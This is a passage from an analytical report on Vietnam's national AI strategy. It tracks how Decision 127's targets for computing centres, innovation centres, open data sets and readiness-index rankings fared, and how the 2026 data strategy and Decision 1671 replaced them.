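- The National Innovation Center works on AI among other fields. With Nvidia and the Hanoi University of Science and Technology, it launched a programme called AI Vietnam Academy in August 2025, and Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung asked for its rapid expansion across the country, according to VietnamPlus' *Deputy PM urges quick replication of AI Vietnam Academy nationwide*.
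- The same university has an AI centre with Naver, a South Korean internet company. Hanoi Times reports the hope that it will become a hub for AI solutions in Southeast Asia and the world, which closely matches the vision in Decision 127.
- The National Data Centre has launched an innovation centre for using data and researching "strategic platforms", as Vietnam News Agency's *National Data Centre No.1 to help accelerate digital transformation* reports. Its subject is data more than AI.

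Only the university's centre with Naver specialises in AI, and it is not obviously a national institution, since it is a partnership between one university and one company. Hanoi Times mentions the strategy's targets in the same article but does not say that the centre counts towards them. The centre would fit just as well among the ten key research and training institutions due by 2025, so officials could count it twice.

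Under a broad definition, all three organisations would count and Vietnam would meet the 2030 target early, but none might count if the definition required a national body that works only on AI.

### How a database becomes an open data set

The target of 50 open data sets depends on work inside many ministries. Decision 127 describes most of the process, though it scatters the steps across several task lists:

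1. The information ministry lists the databases that agencies must share with one another or open to outsiders.
2. The ministry that owns a database puts its records into a standard form, so that two hospitals, for example, use the same code for the same disease.
3. Officials set rules on who may see the data and make sure that it does not expose personal information.
4. The agency adds the data to the national portal, where outsiders can find it.

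Only the industry, agriculture and health ministries had an explicit duty to do this. The transport and environment ministries also hold data that AI developers could use, such as traffic flows and pollution readings, but their duties focused more on promoting applications.

Government agencies can also share data with each other without opening it to the public. The Government of Vietnam's decree on compulsory data sharing, *Quy định về kết nối, chia sẻ dữ liệu bắt buộc*, covers ministries, courts, prosecutors, local governments and other parts of the political system. It should make government work better, since agencies can use each other's records instead of asking citizens for the same papers again. But a farm register that the agriculture ministry shares only with other agencies does not count towards the target of 50 open datasets.

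It is not known how many of the 50 data sets exist. Vietnam News Agency reports that the National Data Centre has gathered 157 million "datasets" from 16 national and sectoral databases, but these are probably individual records. They are held in a repository for government use, and nothing in the agency's report suggests that outsiders can download them. The 2021 target also sets no minimum size for a data set, so one province's rainfall for a single year could count as much as the whole country's health statistics.

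### Decision 1308 and the national AI database

The July 2026 data strategy drops the fixed number. By 2030 every ministry and province must regularly publish good-quality open data, and every open data set on the national portal must be standardised and easy to reuse. These targets cover far more agencies than the 2021 target did, but they do not guarantee a large supply, because a portal with few data sets could still meet the quality standard. Putting the national open-data portal into operation is still one of the strategy's tasks.

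Decision 1308 gives agencies stronger reasons to act than Decision 127 did. The public security ministry will rank the data of every ministry and province each year, and the results will affect how their leaders are held accountable. Organisations that process a million records or more will be audited every two years. Agencies must also adopt a national data dictionary, a common set of definitions and codes that makes it easier to combine data from different sources.

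The main new resource for AI is a national AI data store at the National Data Centre. Officials will list data sets in essential areas, such as the Vietnamese language and readings from connected devices. By 2030, agencies must clean, anonymise and label every listed data set for AI training, then load it into the store. The government wants the store to help developers build at least 150 Vietnamese data products, services and AI models.

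Companies, research institutes and universities may use the store only under rules that the authorities set, so it is not open data in the sense of Decision 127. Decision 1308 also plans at least five exchanges where organisations can trade data. It plans fees for using information in national databases, though some uses in the public interest may be exempt. Controlled access suits sensitive material such as medical records, which the state could not safely publish, but it leaves small research groups dependent on official permission and perhaps on their ability to pay.

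The science ministry's more generous computing proposal of December 2025 included an open data centre for AI, which the ministry would run at the National Data Centre. Access would be free or discounted, depending on the user. The centre was to hold 200 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Vietnamese text by 2028–2030. Images, video and audio would follow, along with specialist data for six sectors, including health, farming and law.

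The national AI database is a separate project from the data store, despite the similar name. It comes from Decision 367/QD-TTg, the plan for implementing the AI law. *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2026) says the database will also be housed at the National Data Centre. The science ministry sets the standards for AI data and handles technical regulations and algorithm models, while the public security ministry provides the infrastructure and security. Decision 1308 lists the database and the data store as separate tasks, so progress on the database would not by itself give developers more training data.

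These changes moved much of the practical control over data away from the science ministry. In 2021 that ministry led the open data sets project, and the information ministry, which it later absorbed, wrote the rules on sharing. The public security ministry now runs the data store, the sharing platform and the rankings, and reports to the Prime Minister on the data strategy.

### The state of each target

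| Target in Decision 127 | Lead body | Latest known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national computing centre by 2025 | Not specified | Met only if National Data Centre No. 1 counts; its AI computing was incomplete in July 2026 | VGP; Prime Minister of Vietnam |
| Public security ministry's centre, by 2030 | Ministry of Public Security | Site open since 18 August 2025; processor count and current outside access unknown | Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security; Prime Minister of Vietnam |
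| Defence ministry's centre, by 2030 | Ministry of National Defence | Unknown; Viettel had a large AI system in June 2026, with no confirmed link to the target | TOP500 |
| Academy's centre, by 2030 | Vietnam Academy of Science and Technology | Unknown; the Academy moved under the Party in 2026 | VAST |
| Shared computing network, by 2030 | Information ministry, now part of the science ministry, for linking arrangements | Still a goal in August 2026, now led by the public security ministry | Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security; Prime Minister of Vietnam |
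| Two AI innovation centres by 2025, three by 2030 | Ministry of Science and Technology, without a dedicated programme | Number unknown; three possible candidates | VietnamPlus; Hanoi Times; Vietnam News Agency |
| 50 open data sets by 2030 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Number unknown; the July 2026 data strategy sets percentage targets instead | Prime Minister of Vietnam |

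## Results against the targets and the new strategy of 2026

Vietnam met both of Decision 127's ranking targets for 2025 on the Government AI Readiness Index, which the decision's drafters relied on. In the 2025 edition, it ranked 45th in the world, within the target of the top 60, and fifth in ASEAN, just within the target of the top five. In earlier editions, much of Vietnam's climb came from the strategy document itself. It is unknown whether Vietnam met the 2025 targets for AI brands and research institutions.

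### Vietnam's place in the readiness index

The index focused on public services for several years. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) used 39 indicators in three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) covers the broader question of how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators in six pillars. Ranks from before and after this change are not strictly comparable.

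ASEAN (2024) lists the ranks of all its members up to 2022, and *Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues, 2022) gives the same ranks for 2022. The table's rankings within ASEAN are calculated from the world ranks.

| Edition | World rank | ASEAN rank | ASEAN members ahead of Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 76 | 7 | Singapore, Malaysia, Brunei, Thailand, Indonesia, Philippines |
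| 2021 | 62 | 6 | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei, Thailand |
| 2022 | 55 | 6 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Philippines |
| 2023 | 59 | 5 | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia |
| 2024 | Unknown | 4 or lower | At least Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand |
| 2025 | 45 | 5 | Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Philippines |

The 2024 entry is based on AITIF's *Thailand's AI Report Card*, which ranks Thailand third in ASEAN for that year. In late October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its latest.

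Vietnam ranked 59th in government AI readiness in 2023, with a score of 54.48, but some Vietnamese media reported a much better rank. *Government ranks 39th in AI readiness* (Bình Minh, 2024) gave the correct score but put Vietnam in 39th place, which Slovenia held with 62.63. Vietnam had slipped four places since 2022, and it moved up to fifth in ASEAN only because the Philippines fell further, from 54th to 65th.

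When Vietnam rose 14 places in the 2021 AI readiness ranking, Ly Hoang Tung, deputy head of the science ministry's high-tech department, attributed the rise to the new strategy, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*. He was probably right, since publishing a strategy by itself added about 8.3 points to a country's score.

The same rule applied in 2023. Without a strategy, Vietnam would have scored about 46.2 that year and ranked 80th in the world and seventh in ASEAN, the same regional rank as in 2020. This suggests that the strategy accounted for most of the climb up to 2023, although some of Vietnam's neighbours had also gained points by publishing strategies.

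Oxford Insights published the 2025 results with incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them with a corrected version in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used the first version, which ranked the Philippines 49th in the world and ninth in its region. Vietnam was not among the eight countries ahead of the Philippines in the region, so it must have ranked sixth or lower in ASEAN. Vietnam met the ASEAN target only after the correction.

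Even the corrected fifth place depends on how the index combines its pillars:

| Pillar, 2025 edition | Vietnam | Philippines | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 53.50 | 84.50 | 77.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 57.41 | 49.50 | 60.28 |
| Governance | 88.05 | 83.34 | 61.25 |
| Public sector adoption | 73.21 | 69.17 | 73.77 |
| Development and diffusion | 47.03 | 43.96 | 44.09 |
| Resilience | 43.28 | 58.17 | 58.27 |

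Indonesia ranked 46th, one place below Vietnam, although its six pillar scores average 62.4 and Vietnam's average 60.4. Ranking by a simple average would have put Vietnam sixth. The index evidently does not use one, since France's six scores average 83.0 and its published total is 80.81.

Vietnam did best on the governance pillar, which covers the rules and principles for developing and using AI. It ranked first in ASEAN and 16th in the world, ahead of the United States. Relative to its neighbours, it did worst on policy capacity, which covers a clear national vision, the resources behind it and international cooperation. The other five leading ASEAN members all scored between 77 and 88 on that pillar. Decision 127 gave ministries tasks without money, which may partly explain Vietnam's low score.

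Vietnam has already reached the 2030 target for its world rank on this index. To reach the ASEAN target, it would have to overtake the Philippines, which ranked 43rd.

### Research, patents, brands and institutions

Measures of research and industry are a fairer test of the ranking targets than measures of government readiness. One such measure is the index's development and diffusion pillar, which covers skilled people, the maturity of the AI sector and the spread of the technology. Vietnam ranked 36th in the world and fourth in ASEAN on this pillar, behind Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

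Vietnam ranked 49th in the world for AI patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants in 2023, according to Stanford University data used in the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*. It was third in ASEAN, behind Singapore (7th) and Malaysia (34th) and just ahead of Thailand (51st). It is unclear how many countries the ranking covers, and since Indonesia was 55th, Vietnam may have been near the bottom of a short list.

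Vietnam therefore met both its 2025 targets and both its 2030 targets on each of these measures. But this is weak evidence that the strategy worked. Patents usually take years to move from application to grant, so many granted by 2023 probably came from work that began before 2021. A ranking by AI papers published since 2021 would be a better test, but in its comparison of papers per head, the OECD reports only that Singapore published three times as many as the next-best ASEAN member.

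The number of AI brands with regional prestige is unknown, so nobody outside government can check whether Vietnam met its 2025 target of five. In August 2026 the science ministry opened its annual awards for "Make in Viet Nam" digital products, which included an AI category for the first time, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). The awards could help identify such brands, but they would reflect the opinion of Vietnamese judges rather than a product's reputation elsewhere in the region.

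It is also unknown which ten research and training institutions the government counted as new or upgraded by 2025. The government later chose ten universities and academies to develop AI training centres, but their work runs from 2026 to 2030, after the 2025 date.

### The review of progress up to 2025

The preliminary review should have answered such questions, and at least one province, Quang Ngai, sent in its report. It is unknown whether the science ministry completed a national summary. Without one, there is no official account of which 2025 targets Vietnam met.

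Other assessments are incomplete. Tung's explanation of the 2021 rise concerned one index in the strategy's first year. The United Nations Development Programme's *AI for Public Good* was more critical. It credited Vietnam with "steady progress" and said the strategy positioned the country to use AI for social and economic development. But it also said that Vietnam lagged behind Singapore and Thailand, and warned that AI could become an imported technology that might not meet local needs.

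The index scores support both views. In 2023 Vietnam scored 69.04 for government but only 37.82 for its technology sector. Hankins and colleagues warned that governments with immature technology sectors may have to buy from foreign companies, whose systems may have been trained on data that do not fit the country. Vietnam has gained on its neighbours since then. It was 22 places behind Thailand in 2023 and 11 behind in 2025, though the change of method may explain some of this.

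### The 2025 draft revision

The science ministry's draft of May 2025, issued in the name of the Prime Minister, would have amended Decision 127 and kept its 2030 end date. The draft cites Politburo Resolution 57 and the government's action programme for that resolution. Resolution 57, of December 2024, called for breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation.

The draft raised the regional target to ASEAN's top three and tied the ranking to government readiness for AI. This would have settled what kind of index to use. It would also have changed what the target measured, because a country can have a well-prepared government but few AI researchers or companies.

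Two other targets were far larger than anything in the 2021 plans. The draft called for 50,000 AI specialists, while the original drafters had proposed 800 specialists and 8,000 engineers for 2030. It also called for 20,000 graphics processors, 2,500 times as many as in the eight-processor machine that Viettel installed at Hoa Lac. The number of processors is also a better guide to computing power than the number of centres.

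The draft also set aside fixed shares of state funds for AI. This would have protected AI spending from other claims on ministries' budgets, though ministries might have met part of the requirement by relabelling existing projects as AI.

The government apparently never adopted the draft. By the time Iida and colleagues finished their report on 2025, Vietnam had announced a new strategy and was preparing an AI law.

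### Why the government wrote a new strategy

The replacement followed from the AI law. The plan for carrying out that law, Decision 367 of 28 February 2026, requires the government to draw up and issue a national AI strategy and the science ministry to lead its updating at least every three years (LuatVietnam, *In 2026, the National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence to updated*).

Decision 127 had no provision for regular revision, so it was due for replacement only five years into a ten-year plan. Its successor dates from August 2026, so the first update is due by August 2029, before the deadline for the 2030 targets. The ministry could use that update to correct targets that prove unrealistic, or to lower any that it is about to miss.

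### What Decision 1671 changed

Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the new strategy, Decision 1671, on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Chiến lược quốc gia về trí tuệ nhân tạo đến năm 2030* (2026). It calls for "nationwide AI transformation", which means designing services, products and organisations around AI from the start. Decision 127 mostly encouraged ministries to add AI to what they already did. For example, a licensing office that might have added a chatbot to its website under Decision 127 would now be expected to redesign its whole application process so that software checks each file first.

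The table compares the 2030 targets. The figures for Decision 1671 come from Kim Loan (2026), *Gov't approves National AI Strategy*, and from the Viet Nam News report on the ministry's press briefing. "None announced" means that neither source gives such a target.

| Subject | Decision 127 | Decision 1671 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional rank | ASEAN's top 4 in AI research, development and application | Southeast Asia's top 3 in AI research and development | Raised, but without application |
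| World rank | Top 50 | None announced | Apparently dropped |
| AI brands | 10 with regional prestige | At least 10 that can compete in regional and international markets | Kept and reworded |
| National computing centres | 3 | None announced | Apparently dropped; the July 2026 data strategy has its own target |
| National AI innovation centres | 3 | None announced | Apparently dropped |
| Open data sets | 50 | None announced | Apparently dropped |
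| Institutions in ASEAN's leading 20 | At least 1 | None announced | Apparently dropped |
| Shared national AI platforms | No figure | At least 5 | New |
| Vietnamese-language AI models | No figure | At least 8 | New |
| Government use of AI | Wide use by 2025, with no figure | AI support for all online public services and all administrative files; weekly use by all public employees | Made measurable |
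| AI in the economy | Growth in "a number of industries" | About 6% of GDP; exports of about $5 billion; use by about 60% of companies; labour productivity up 10–15% in sectors that apply AI | Made measurable |

The new regional target is higher, but Vietnam may already have met it. It ranked third in ASEAN for AI patents per head in 2023, three years before the government set the goal. The published accounts include no index for this target either. The government tied the rank to research and development instead of government readiness, which the 2025 draft had used.

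Most of the targets that the new strategy seems to have dropped were for things the state would build or release, such as centres and data sets. The new targets mostly measure how widely people use AI and what it adds to the economy. This is closer to what the public might care about, since an innovation centre has little value if no company uses it. But centres are easier to count than a share of GDP is to measure. The 6% figure depends on what counts as the "AI economy". A narrow definition might include only companies that sell AI, while a broad one could include any factory that uses it. The export target similarly depends on whether phones and other devices that contain some AI count.

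The targets for government use are easy to check, but they could also be easy to meet without much benefit. An official who asks a chatbot one question a week would count as a user, and a simple program that looks for missing pages might count as AI support for an administrative file. Waiting times, processing costs and error rates would be better measures, but the announced targets include none of them.

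Decision 1671 assigns responsibility more clearly than Decision 127, which did not assign its headline targets to anyone in particular. The heads of ministries and provinces must now lead the work personally and answer to the Prime Minister for their assigned targets. The new strategy also requires regularly updated progress indicators for ministries, sectors, provinces and the whole country. If every province had to report on the same indicators, it would be harder to present ordinary digitisation as AI, as Quang Ngai's report did. The published accounts do not identify who will check the figures.

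Individual tasks may still be loosely defined. The State Bank of Vietnam leads a task called "AI for banking" from 2026 to 2030, which is expected to produce models, products and services that use AI in banks. Unlike most of the bank's tasks in Decision 127, this one has a specified output, but it has no numerical target or quality standard.

Under the strategy, the state will ensure funding through orders, assigned tasks and competitive bidding. It also plans to attract private and international investment, and to study offering tax incentives and help with interest payments. Neither account includes a total budget or the fixed shares of state funds in the 2025 draft, so ministries may have to compete for money as before.

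Safe and trustworthy AI governance, which Decision 127 barely covered, is one of the new strategy's nine pillars. On the day the strategy was approved, the science ministry also launched an online portal for AI procedures and declarations, and a national database of AI systems to support monitoring and inspection.

### Whether Decision 127 is still in force

It is unclear whether Decision 1671 formally repeals Decision 127. The State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* says the new decision took effect on the day it was signed but does not mention the older one.

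Whether Decision 127 remains in force matters most for the targets that the new strategy seems to have dropped. If it does, the science ministry is still formally responsible for the project to provide 50 open data sets by 2030. If Decision 1671 repealed it, that target lapsed in August 2026, when the number of data sets was still unknown. Ministries will probably follow the newer text either way, because their leaders now have to answer for its targets.
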